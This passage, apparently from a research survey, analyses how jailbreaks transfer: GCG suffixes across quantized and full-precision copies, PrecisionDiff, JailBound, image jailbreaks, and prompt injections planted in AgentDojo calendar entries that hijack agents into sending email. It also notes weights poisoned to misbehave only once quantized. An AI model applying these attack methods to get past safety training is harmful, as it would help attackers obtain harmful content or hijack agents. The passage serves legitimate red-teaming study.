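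The original rule was much worse, finding a third of the refusals in a sample that deliberately included known problem cases. One family of models used curly apostrophes, which the rule's list of phrases didn't contain, so the rule missed those refusals.

In Kaya's experiments, the effect of 4-bit compression depended on how the reply began. When the reply was prefilled with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the default 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Human labels gave a larger difference. Kaya found no significant change when the model wrote its own opening. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the original when it wrote its own opening, but showed no change after a compliant one. This could matter for GCG suffixes in particular, because the search optimizes only for an agreeing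 opening. A 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B might continue where the original would stop, though Kaya didn't test suffixes.

### A suffix meant to work only on the 4-bit copy

Agnihotri and colleagues then asked whether an attacker could widen the gap on purpose. They adapted GCG to search for a suffix that would make the INT4 copy of Qwen3-4B, but not the BF16 original, agree to a request. They optimized a single suffix on 24 SORRY-Bench requests and tested it on 426 other requests. They scored the replies in two ways, with a model trained to grade SORRY-Bench answers and with a rule that looks for refusal phrases. The table shows the percentage of the 426 requests that each method counted as successful.

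| Judge and version | Without suffix | With suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Grading model, BF16 | 35.92 | 32.63 |
| Grading model, INT4 | 44.13 | 46.24 |
| **Gap** | **8.22** | **13.62** |
| Refusal phrases, BF16 | 38.26 | 44.60 |
| Refusal phrases, INT4 | 46.24 | 80.05 |
| **Gap** | **7.98** | **35.45** |

The rates without a suffix are well above the 14.67% and 19.00% in the earlier test of the same model because the two tests used different judge models.

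As scored by the grading model, the suffix widened the gap between the original and the copy by 5.4 points, mostly by making the original more cautious. With the suffix attached, the original fulfilled 14 fewer requests and the copy fulfilled 9 more. An attacker trying to jailbreak the copy would have gained almost nothing by adding the suffix.

The phrase rule overstates how well the same suffix works. It counted 341 of the copy's replies as successes, but the grading model counted only 197, so at least 144 replies contained no refusal phrase and still didn't fulfil the request. The search had rewarded agreeing openings, and on a subset of 64 requests, the number of INT4 replies that began with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37. The suffix had become a jumble of words that included something like a formatting instruction, which 41 of the copy's 64 replies followed. The suffix also raised the number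 of the original model's replies that opened with a refusal from 14 to 33.

This is weak evidence for a vulnerability specific to the compressed copy. Agnihotri and colleagues tested one model family with one random seed and gave no confidence intervals, so chance could account for a 5.4-point change in the gap. The suffix also raised the gap much more on the 24 requests used in the search, from −4 to 25 points, so part of its effect was specific to those requests. They didn't search for suffixes that work only on the full-precision model, which would have shown whether the compressed copy is easier to attack.

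Poisoned weights are a different threat from the suffix search, which leaves the developer's weights unchanged. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can publish a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once a user quantizes it.

### PrecisionDiff and the search for disagreement

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, built a tool called PrecisionDiff that looks for a separate suffix for each request. It runs the same weights at two precisions and searches for the suffix s that minimizes

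loss_low(agree | request + s) + λ × loss_high(refuse | request + s)

Each loss is small when the model at that precision is likely to begin its reply in the way named in the brackets. λ sets how much the refusal loss counts, and Wang and colleagues set it to 1, so the two losses count equally. A suffix scores well only if the lower-precision version is likely to agree and the higher-precision version is likely to refuse. Ordinary GCG uses only the agreement loss, on one version of the model.

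Wang and colleagues tested three pairs of number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses 10 of them for a number's digits, while BF16 uses 7 and leaves more for the range of sizes it can hold. FP16 therefore rounds more finely, but they call BF16 the higher precision because developers usually train in it. INT16 and INT8 store whole numbers in 16 and 8 bits.

The main experiment used 50 harmful requests and up to 500 search steps per request, with random choice switched off. The table gives the share of requests for which the search found a suffix that made the lower-precision version comply while the higher-precision version refused.

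| Model | BF16 and FP16 | BF16 and INT16 | INT16 and INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 78.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 68.0% | 64.0% | 98.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 94.0% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| **Average** | **84.0%** | **83.4%** | **99.5%** |

When Wang and colleagues loaded both copies at the same precision, the outputs were bit-for-bit identical, so the disagreements come from the number format rather than some other source of randomness.

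The percentages are high partly because the experiment counts a reply as a jailbreak if its first sentence contains no refusal phrase, even if the reply does not fulfill the request. A third of the copy's replies to the SORRY-Bench suffix contained no refusal phrase but did not fulfill the request. Some of PrecisionDiff's divergent prompts may likewise produce a refusal at one precision and an empty reply at the other.

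A request also counts if the two versions disagree at any step of the search. The program tests a new suffix at each step, so a 500-step search can have 500 chances to produce a disagreement. If 1% of the suffixes caused a disagreement, independently of each other, the chance of at least one in 500 steps would be more than 99%. Real steps are not independent, because each suffix differs from the last by only a token or so, but the example shows how rare disagreements can produce a rate close to 100%.

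Standard GCG is the most useful comparison for ordinary jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues ran it for 200 steps on the FP16 version and checked its suffixes for disagreement with BF16. It produced a divergent suffix at some step for 50% of the requests on Vicuna-7B and 8% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 72% and 68% for PrecisionDiff with the same number of steps. The rates for random search were 2% on Vicuna and zero on Llama-2.

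When a GCG search turns a refusal into compliance, the two versions of the model may switch a few steps apart. The suffixes tested between the two switches count as divergent even if the final suffix works on both versions. If the steps were independent, one divergent suffix in about 290 would be enough to give Vicuna's 50% rate, so that rate doesn't show that half of all GCG jailbreaks on Vicuna fail at another precision. The 8% rate for Llama-2 could be just as misleading, but too low, because GCG may seldom have jailbroken Llama-2 within 200 steps, and a search that never succeeds has little chance to diverge.

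Disagreements also run both ways. In another 200-step test, Wang and colleagues searched for prompts that worked in FP16 and failed in BF16, then for the reverse:

| Model | Works in FP16, fails in BF16 | Works in BF16, fails in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 62% | 52% |
| Llama-2 7B | 68% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B | 72% | 62% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to developers aligning most models in BF16, which they say makes the models refuse more reliably in that format. But with 50 requests per model, only Mistral's gap is clearly larger than chance, and Llama-2's is in the opposite direction. The safer reading is that a prompt that fails in either 16-bit format may still work in the other.

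The experiment proves that divergent prompts exist for most harmful requests, even between versions that share every weight, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary jailbreak diverges. The 8-bit results illustrate how different the two can be. PrecisionDiff found a divergent suffix between INT16 and INT8 for almost every request, after about 21 steps on average. Yet Kaya, using different software and models, found that compressing to 8 bits with the default method didn't significantly change how often models complied.

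### Why prompts near the boundary flip

At each step, a language model scores every possible token and, with random sampling turned off, picks the one with the highest score. Du and colleagues state that rounding changes this choice if and only if it raises another token's score, relative to the top token's, by more than the original gap between the two. The smallest such gap, between the top two tokens, is called the margin.

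The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, because a model often settles whether to refuse in the first few tokens of its reply. Suppose two prompts both work on a 4-bit copy. The best agreeing token scores 0.3 higher than the best refusing token on prompt A, and 3.0 higher on prompt B. Suppose also that moving from the copy to the 16-bit original shifts the scores by 0.5 in favor of refusing.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
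|---|---|---|
| Margin for agreeing on the 4-bit copy | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Shift between the copy and the original | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Margin for agreeing on the original | −0.2 | +2.5 |
| Result on the original | Refuses | Complies |

Both prompts looked equally successful on the local machine. Prompt A was close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a small shift was enough to make the original model refuse it. Prompt B was far past the boundary and still works. If the shift were 0.5 in the other direction, both would transfer, and some prompts that narrowly failed on the copy would work on the original.

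Measurements of ordinary text generation match this pattern closely. Du and colleagues gave the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and FP16. On the 59 problems where the outputs differed, the median margin at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and 30 were exact ties. Where the outputs agreed, the median margin at matched points was about 5.9. The accumulated rounding error was about the same in both groups, so its size didn't determine which outputs changed.

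Changing the precision can shift borderline outcomes in either direction, so many individual outcomes may change while the average stays the same. In Du and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-3B, 19 of 100 math problems switched between right and wrong, with nine correct only in BF16 and ten correct only in FP16. Kaya found the same pattern in refusals. After a compliant opening, the 8-bit copies of the three models got a different verdict from the original on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, with no significant change in the overall rate. A tester who compared only the overall rates would miss these changes.

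*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) quantifies how quickly the risk of a flip falls as the margin grows in reward models, which score replies for use in training. If rounding causes a random shift of typical size σ, a comparison with margin m flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a flip is 31% when the margin is half the typical shift, about 2% when it is twice the shift, and about 0.1% when it is three times the shift. Across 30 combinations of model and compression method, 89–100% of the flips happened where the margin was less than twice the typical shift.

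The formula did worse for language models acting as judges, which are closer to chatbots. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including some with margins three to five times the typical shift. A wide margin on the compressed copy is a good sign that a jailbreak will transfer, but it doesn't guarantee it.

Research on AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, also suggests that most failures are shared between precisions. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that compressed agents mostly made the same mistakes as the originals, only more often, and that just 0.18% of the failures were new. Its explanation is that a small shift promotes whichever option was already a close second. If refusals work the same way, then when a 4-bit copy answers a request that the original refuses, the original was usually close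 to answering it too, and might do so on a second or third attempt.

Random shifts explain only part of the difference between precisions. When Kaya scaled the real rounding errors of Llama-3.2-3B to half their size, the model's predictions of ordinary text barely changed, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts fell 5.8 percentage points below the original's. The random errors Kaya tested had no such consistent effect, so the real ones seem to have moved the whole boundary between refusal and compliance instead of pushing prompts across it in both directions. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the change between formats as a systematic shift.

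A large systematic shift could also account for Kadadekar's worst cases. A small shift could cause a loss of 62 points only if the original model was already close to answering most harmful requests. The boundary explanation predicts which prompts are at risk on a given copy, but not how far each copy will shift, which can only be determined by comparing it with the original.

The important unknown about a local jailbreak is how far past the model's refusal boundary it lies. A search that stops at its first success tends to find prompts that are only just past the boundary, which may partly explain why optimized prompts lost about 20 points when moved between versions of Vicuna 13B. A handwritten prompt kept because it works on many requests has probably passed a harder test. Neither idea has direct support yet, because none of these experiments measured how far past the boundary ordinary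 jailbreaks lie on a compressed copy and then tried the same prompts on the original model.

The comparison is less clear when the target is a served model, because the provider may round numbers too. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) kept model weights at 16 bits and compressed only the cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier part of a conversation. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, one standard 8-bit cache format turned 30.3% of the uncompressed Qwen2.5-7B's refusals into compliance, and a more precise 8-bit format turned 7.1%.

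Other models lost refusals at very different precisions. In simulations with a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost 15.2%, while the Llama and Gemma models lost most of theirs only at 2 bits. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits, as expected if most of its refusals had similar margins and the shift exceeded them only at 2 bits.

A model's answer can also depend on the other prompts the server is processing. Servers handle requests in batches, and Abbas and colleagues found that with one common 8-bit method, rearranging a batch changed some of a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Rearranging changed 57–119% as many answers as compressing the model from 16 bits to 8 did. NF4, the 4-bit format in the same software, did not have this problem.

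A local jailbreak that fails on the 16-bit release may still work on a hosted version of the same model, if the provider's rounding happens to make the model comply again instead of refusing. The reverse can also happen. An outsider usually doesn't know which formats a provider uses, so testing the published 16-bit weights only approximates testing the system that users reach.

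## From a small Qwen model to larger ones and to hosted frontier models

An attacker can also take a jailbreak from a small open-weight model to a larger one, or to another developer's hosted model. These models differ from the small one in much more than precision. Published success rates for these transfers range from under 2% to nearly 90%. Much of that variation comes from what the researchers counted and what kind of prompt they sent.

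### What the 2023 figures describe

The best-known figures come from Zou and colleagues, who wrote that suffixes optimized on two sizes of Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 for 87.9% of requests, on GPT-4 for 53.6% and on Claude 2 for 2.1%. The paper's detailed results are lower for both OpenAI models, and the test was more lenient than that wording suggests.

The researchers used GCG to find a single suffix that would work for 25 harmful requests at once on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. They ran the search twice from different random starting points. A third search added two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight chat model. They sent hosted models 388 new requests with the suffixes attached. They counted a request as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

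| What they sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with an instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 |
| Any of these four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 |

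The headline figures correspond to the last row, where the attacker gets up to four tries at each request. An attacker using only the better of two suffixes from Vicuna would have succeeded on about a third of requests to either OpenAI model. GPT-4 had already answered 8.0% of the plain requests, so the suffix added about 26 points. The highest figure for GPT-4 in the detailed results is 46.9%, not 53.6%. The paper reports 66.0% for Google's PaLM 2, but the researchers also checked eight replies to each prompt for that model, so a request had up to 32 chances to succeed.

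These are unconditional success rates on the target, but they should be close to the conditional transfer rate because the suffixes rarely failed on the models they were optimized on. A suffix that Zou and colleagues optimized only on Vicuna-7B worked on that model for 98% of new requests.

The choice of source models strongly affected transfer. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, while the rate on GPT-4 fell by five percentage points. A tester using only the Vicuna suffixes would have concluded that Claude 1 was almost immune. Zou and colleagues suggest that their suffixes worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

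Longer searches also didn't always help. During the 500-step search on Vicuna and Guanaco, the success rate on hosted models rose in the first half and then fell, even though the suffix's fit to its source models kept improving slightly. This looks like overfitting, which may also explain part of the loss between versions of Vicuna 13B. Failed transfers were often easy to repair. One researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all then worked.

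### Attempts to reproduce the transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed the general claim that jailbreak suffixes transfer between models. They tested suffixes across 13 open-weight models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Models trained on human preferences between pairs of replies were very hard to jailbreak, even with a suffix optimized directly on them.

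The results for images were even more negative. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), which was inspired by GCG, looked for a single image that would jailbreak many models that accept both pictures and text. It studied more than 40 such models and found it very difficult to make an image that transferred broadly. Transfer partly succeeded between models that had started from identical weights and then received extra training. It failed when one model had learned to handle images in a single stage of training and the other in two. The paper suggests that an image may give the search so much freedom that it finds a solution specific to the source model.

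Both studies used open-weight models, so neither contradicts the 2023 measurements on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But they show that those measurements predicted transfer poorly for other source and target models.

### From Qwen3-4B to seven other models

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr retested GCG on newer models. They used it to hijack AI agents rather than to get harmful content from a model. For example, a user asks the agent who is coming to an event, and an attacker has planted an instruction in the calendar entry to send an email to someone else. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the planted instruction.

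The agents worked in AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, banking, travel booking and a messaging service. A program checked whether the agent had taken the unwanted action, such as sending the email. This avoids most of the trouble with judges, but success is harder to achieve than in a jailbreak because the agent has to call the right tool with the right details.

Each planted text stated the attacker's goal in plain English, with 15 optimized tokens before it and 15 after. In the single-task version, GCG searched for the best tokens for one combination of user task and attacker's goal. In the universal version, it searched for one set of tokens that would work across 18 combinations. Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times on Qwen3-4B and tried every result six times.

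Across all 80 combinations, the single-task attack succeeded on Qwen3-4B 23.0% of the time and the universal attack 24.1%. For the transfer test, the researchers kept only 20 combinations for which a search had produced a working injection. They then sent those injections unchanged to seven other models. The last two columns show each model's success rate divided by the rate on the source model, Qwen3-4B.

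| Model | Single-task | Universal | Single-task, share of source rate | Universal, share of source rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% | 40% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% | 40% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% | 35% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3% | 16% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% | about 3% or less | about 4% or less |

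The selection explains why the source rates are so much higher here than on the full set. It is sensible because an attacker wouldn't bother to send injections that had failed on the local model, and it brings the last two columns close to a conditional transfer rate. On the same 20 combinations, Qwen3-32B was less than half as vulnerable to the single-task attack as the small model. Comparing its 24.7% with the small model's 23.0% on the full set would wrongly suggest that the two were about equally vulnerable.

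The 61.3% may also exaggerate the loss if it comes from the same runs used to select the working injections, since some of those injections probably succeeded by chance.

The target model's size seems to matter less than whether it is the source model. Qwen3-32B has eight times as many parameters as the source, and the single-task rate on it was 37 points lower. Qwen3-235B is about seven times as large as Qwen3-32B and has a different design, in which only part of the network handles each token, but the single-task rate was practically the same on both. The universal rate fell by another six points, which is too little to interpret because all the universal rates come from four sets of optimized tokens.

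Some of the success on the larger Qwen models may not be due to those tokens. On Qwen3-4B, stating the attacker's goal in plain words worked about 25% of the time in the messaging tasks, 20% in the banking tasks, and almost never in the other two areas. Hofer and colleagues don't report how often the plain instruction worked on the seven targets. If the 20 selected combinations include many easy ones, the larger Qwen models could be following the plain instruction regardless of the tokens around it.

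The results for the hosted models are clearer because low success rates leave less room for other explanations. Each rate comes from about 480 runs, and all were under 2%, or fewer than ten successes, except on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the universal attack succeeded about 37 times. The attack therefore lost nearly all of its effectiveness on other developers' models, but kept at least a third of it on a model 59 times larger from the same developer.

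Still, these rates come from one method on one small source model. Hofer and colleagues note that searching on several source models at once, as Zou's team did, might improve transfer between developers' models. They also cite AutoInject, a 2026 method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write suffixes for injections. It had high success rates against several frontier models in AgentDojo. But they also cite a large public competition in which 95 successful attacks on a Qwen model failed on every closed model.

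When the researchers replaced GCG's gradient-guided choices with random ones but kept the same test for picking the best candidate, the attack on Qwen3-4B worked about as well (33% against 25% with gradients, on two of the four areas). This kind of search needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, which a compressed copy also produces. The need for gradients may therefore be a weaker reason to attack the full-precision weights than it looks, at least for injections.

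### JailBound and its much higher rates

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report far more transfer. They searched for jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B and tried them on 45 other models, including nine hosted ones. The average success rate was 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro.

A language model that the researchers trained on about 100,000 examples first puts each harmful request into a pretext, such as a professional who needs the information for a report. The search then adjusts the embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a model represents its tokens) of the words that state the request and of 20 extra tokens. It aims to make an agreeing reply more likely and a refusal less likely. Finally, a program replaces each adjusted embedding with the nearest real token. The rest of the pretext stays the same, so the finished prompt mixes ordinary prose with tokens that may make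 no sense.

The search has two versions, both of which look for prompts that score well. The paper's High-Value branch looks for prompts whose score is stable under small changes, while its Safety-Sensitivity branch looks for prompts whose score changes a lot. In the table, they are labeled "stable" and "sensitive", and the figures are the percentage of prompts that succeeded.

| Model | Stable | Sensitive | Average |
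|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (source) | 71.6 | 48.4 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 | 52.3 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 48.4 | 64.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.7 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1 | 25.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.5 | 40.3 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.4 | 46.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.2 | 56.8 | 47.5 |

Wu and colleagues call these figures transfer success rates, but they define the term as the success rate on the target over all prompts, whether or not a prompt had worked on the source. Of the sensitive prompts, 48.4% worked on the source and 40.3% worked on GPT-5.1. Among the prompts that worked on the source, the success rate on GPT-5.1 could therefore be anywhere from zero, if no prompt worked on both models, to about 83%, if every prompt that worked on GPT-5.1 also worked on the source.

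The judge is also lenient in one respect, because it reads only the reply and cannot check whether it fulfills the request. It is a 14-billion-parameter model that estimates the probability that the reply is unsafe, and a probability of 0.5 or higher counts as a success. Many of the requests are mild by the standards of jailbreak research. The harm categories include misinformation, poor financial or medical advice and emotional dependence on a chatbot, and one success the paper describes was an answer about tax planning. A hosted model may never have learned to refuse some of these requests.

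The paper doesn't report how often the pretexts worked on the hosted models before any optimization. On the 36 open-weight targets, that rate ranged from 5.8% to 42.8% and averaged 22.0%. The optimized prompts from Qwen2.5-14B averaged 46.5% on the same targets, so the search did add something there. On GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro, it may have added a similar amount or almost nothing.

Wu and colleagues also ran the search directly on each of the 36 open-weight targets, starting from the same pretexts. Surprisingly, the resulting prompts had a slightly lower average success rate (44.1%) than those transferred from Qwen2.5-14B (46.5%). The transferred prompts did better on 17 of the 36 models, sometimes by a wide margin. On Qwen2.5-32B, they succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 20.1% for prompts optimized on that model.

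That is hard to believe as a general fact about jailbreaks. On Vicuna 13B, optimized prompts did much worse than a fresh search after only a change of precision, yet here prompts lost no effectiveness on average after a change of developer, size and design. Perhaps the search settings suited Qwen2.5-14B and worked badly elsewhere, which would make the transferred prompts look good by comparison. Wu and colleagues don't explain the gap. Until someone does, the rates are better evidence about this set of prompts than about how much effectiveness jailbreaks lose when moved between models.

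The results also show no advantage in targeting models from the source model's own developer. The ten other Qwen models had an average rate of 47.6%, and the 26 open-weight models from other developers had 46.1%. The highest rates were on OpenChat-3.6-8B (67.7%) and Vicuna-7B (64.8%). In the agent experiment, by contrast, the developer accounted for nearly all the difference. Rates didn't rise or fall steadily with model size either. They were 49.8% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 37.7% on the 3B model and 56.5% on the 32B model. The hosted models had a lower average rate, 31.6%, but they differ from the open-weight ones in size, training and filters, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these.

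The difference between the two searches may be the most useful finding. The sensitive prompts did worse than the stable ones on the source model but better on all 45 targets. Small changes to the sensitive prompts' embeddings also altered the judge's verdict more often, in 14–39% of cases compared with 7–13% for the stable prompts.

The boundary explanation for changes of precision would predict the opposite, since a prompt that tolerates disturbance on the source model should also work on another model. Wu and colleagues suggest that the strongest prompts for the source overfit to it, which agrees with the drop in transfer that Zou's team saw late in their search. A prompt that works by a wide margin on a local copy may be more likely to transfer if the target shares the copy's weights, but less likely if it doesn't.

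### Why the two experiments disagree

Two hosted models appear in both experiments, so the disagreement isn't just a matter of testing different targets.

| Model | Injections from Qwen3-4B | Jailbreaks from Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | 16.1% and 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% and 7.7% | 32.4% and 46.0% |

Part of the gap probably arises because the jailbreaks are mostly readable, while the injections surround their instruction with noise. A hosted model presumably interprets ordinary prose much as Qwen does, but there is no reason to expect it to react to a jumble of tokens in the same way. But two findings count against this as the main cause. Noise from Vicuna worked on GPT-4 for about a third of requests in 2023, and readable injections don't seem to transfer well either. The 95 competition attacks that failed on every closed model came from contestants,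 who presumably wrote many of them in plain language. Hofer and colleagues also found that readable injections that worked on Qwen3-4B often posed as commands from an authority, a style that GPT-5 mostly ignored when they attacked it directly.

The difference in task looks more important. A chatbot fails the jailbreak test if it writes something the judge considers more likely unsafe than safe. An agent fails the injection test only if it abandons or extends its user's task and carries out a specific action correctly. Hofer and colleagues report that GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking for more details, which defeats the attack. A chatbot that hesitated like this but then gave half an answer could still count as jailbroken.

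Selection should have raised the agent experiment's transfer rates relative to *JailBound*'s, which makes the gap more surprising. The agent experiment kept only combinations with a working injection on the source, while *JailBound* sent everything. The missing baseline could easily outweigh the effect of selection. If Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20% or 30% of the pretexts without any optimization, as several open-weight models did, most of its 39.2% average would be unrelated to the local search.

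The source models also differ in size, with Qwen2.5-14B having more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B. A prompt that works on a more capable model may be more likely to transfer, but neither experiment varied its source model, so neither can test this.

A fairly small experiment could distinguish between these explanations by sending both kinds of prompt, along with the plain requests, to the same hosted models for both tasks. For now, the under-2% figures shouldn't reassure a provider about jailbreaks, because they measure something else. The 33% and 47% figures are also poor estimates of the chance that a jailbreak found on a local model will work on a hosted one. They include prompts that failed on the local model and requests that the target might have answered anyway. They also come from a search on a 16-bit model, so using a compressed model would add another mismatch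 between source and target.

In both experiments, however, Gemini models were the most vulnerable of the hosted models, even though the source was a Qwen model. A target's own vulnerability seems to matter at least as much as its relation to the source. That vulnerability can change with each release, and the newest hosted models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from November 2025.

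### An open model as a stand-in for its developer's hosted one

Some developers publish small models and sell access to larger ones. An attacker might hope that the small model shares the larger ones' weaknesses, because the same people trained them all with similar data and methods. In *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) used this assumption to design an attack on models that accept images as well as text.

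The researchers considered attackers who send the same harmful request to several models and need only one to answer. For each open-weight stand-in, they trained an image generator to produce pictures that would make the model comply with a given request. They then tried the pictures on a hosted model. Qwen2-VL and GLM-4V-9B stood in for hosted models from their own developers. Gemma 3 stood in for Gemini 1.5 Pro, since Google builds both from the same research. OpenAI had no comparable open model among the candidates, so the researchers used MiniGPT-4, which others had often used to prepare attacks on OpenAI's models.

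The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, as judged by a safety classifier. The four generators trained separately in the first version and together in the second, where each concentrated on the requests it handled best.

| Stand-in | Hosted target | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen-VL-Max | 43.6 | 51.2 |
| GLM-4V-9B | GLM-4V-Plus | 52.1 | 61.2 |
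| Gemma 3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | GPT-4o | 47.7 | 55.2 |
| All four | At least one target complies | 69.5 | 86.8 |

Xiang and colleagues included the right control, which was to pair stand-ins and targets at random. They state that their own pairing did better, but they give no figures for the random pairs, so a reader can't tell whether using a related stand-in adds 2 points or 30.

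The published rates give little sign that a shared developer is a large advantage. The three related pairs averaged 52.8% with joint training, and the unrelated pair reached 55.2%. This is only weak evidence against an advantage, because GPT-4o may have been an easier target than the others. Still, the high rates on Qwen-VL-Max and Gemini 1.5 Pro can't be credited to a shared developer when a stand-in model from outside OpenAI did as well on GPT-4o.

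In a separate test with the same attack and set of requests, images made for Qwen2-VL-7B succeeded 38.5% of the time on that model and 43.6% on Qwen-VL-Max. The rate usually falls on the hosted model, as it did for images made for MiniGPT-4, which succeeded 74.0% of the time on that model and 47.7% on GPT-4o. Either Qwen-VL-Max is easier to jailbreak than Qwen2-VL-7B, or it would have answered some of the requests without a doctored image. The paper includes no test of the hosted models with the plain requests, which would decide between these explanations.

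The last row shows what an attacker gains from trying several services. If success on each of the four targets were independent, the separately trained attacks would have broken at least one of them on about 91% of requests (1 − 0.564 × 0.479 × 0.611 × 0.523). The actual figure was 69.5%, so the attacks tended to succeed on the same requests across targets, probably because some requests are harder to get past any model. Trying all four still raised the success rate well above the 52.1% on the weakest target.

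These rates seem to conflict with the failed search for transferable images across more than 40 models. One reason may be that the earlier researchers wanted a single image that would work for every request, whereas Xiang and colleagues made a new image for each request. Their method also starts with a picture that suits the request and then modifies it. Part of its effect could come from what the picture shows, which another model can recognize, rather than from details that affect only the stand-in model.

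These experiments don't compare related and unrelated stand-ins for text. Hofer and colleagues ran GCG on Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B, but used only the Qwen injections in the seven-model test. Sending the Gemma injections to Gemini 2.5 Flash as well would have shown whether the 1.9% and 7.7% figures rise with a source model from Google.

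## Twenty open-weight models compared: what predicts transfer

Most experiments on transfer use only one or two source models, so they can't show why some pairs of models share jailbreaks and others don't. Angell and colleagues sent the same large set of prompts to 20 open-weight models to find out what predicts transfer. They found that a prompt's success on the source model best predicts its success on the target when the two models process ordinary text in similar ways.

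### The experiment

The models were seven from Meta's Llama family, seven from Google's Gemma and six from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from an existing collection that applies 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329. The strategies include role-plays, persuasive rewrites, simple ciphers such as deleting the vowels, and GCG suffixes from earlier papers. Every model answered every prompt ten times, producing about two million replies. A language model then scored each reply from 0 to 1 using Souly and colleagues' rubric, which gives refusals and empty answers a 0.

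Angell and colleagues call the average of the ten scores a jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. Suppose one prompt scores 0.9 once and zero nine times, while another scores 0.6 every time. The first has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9, and the second has 0.6 for both. The first prompt looks better if only the best reply counts, even though it failed nine times out of ten.

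Such uneven results were common. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten replies received both the lowest and highest possible scores, and for about a quarter, the gap between the lowest and highest scores was at least 0.75. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that even ten replies are nowhere near enough to catch rare harmful answers.

Nobody searched for new jailbreaks on the source models in this part of the study. The results therefore apply most directly to someone who tries known jailbreaks on a local model and keeps the ones that work, and less directly to someone who uses PAIR or GCG to find new ones on it.

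### How to measure whether two models are alike

To compare models, Angell and colleagues gave each of them 10,000 harmless instructions. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each instruction, about 80% of the way through its layers. These activations are a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has made of the text so far. For each instruction, they then found the 100 others with the closest activations, its nearest neighbors. Two models are similar if they produce similar lists of neighbors:

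similarity = neighbors on both lists / neighbors on at least one list

If 59 of the 100 neighbors appear on both lists, the lists contain 100 + 100 − 59 = 141 different instructions, and the similarity is 59/141, or 0.42. The published figure counts the neighbors of all 10,000 instructions together. Two random lists would share about one instruction, for a similarity of 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5, or about 67 shared neighbors out of 100.

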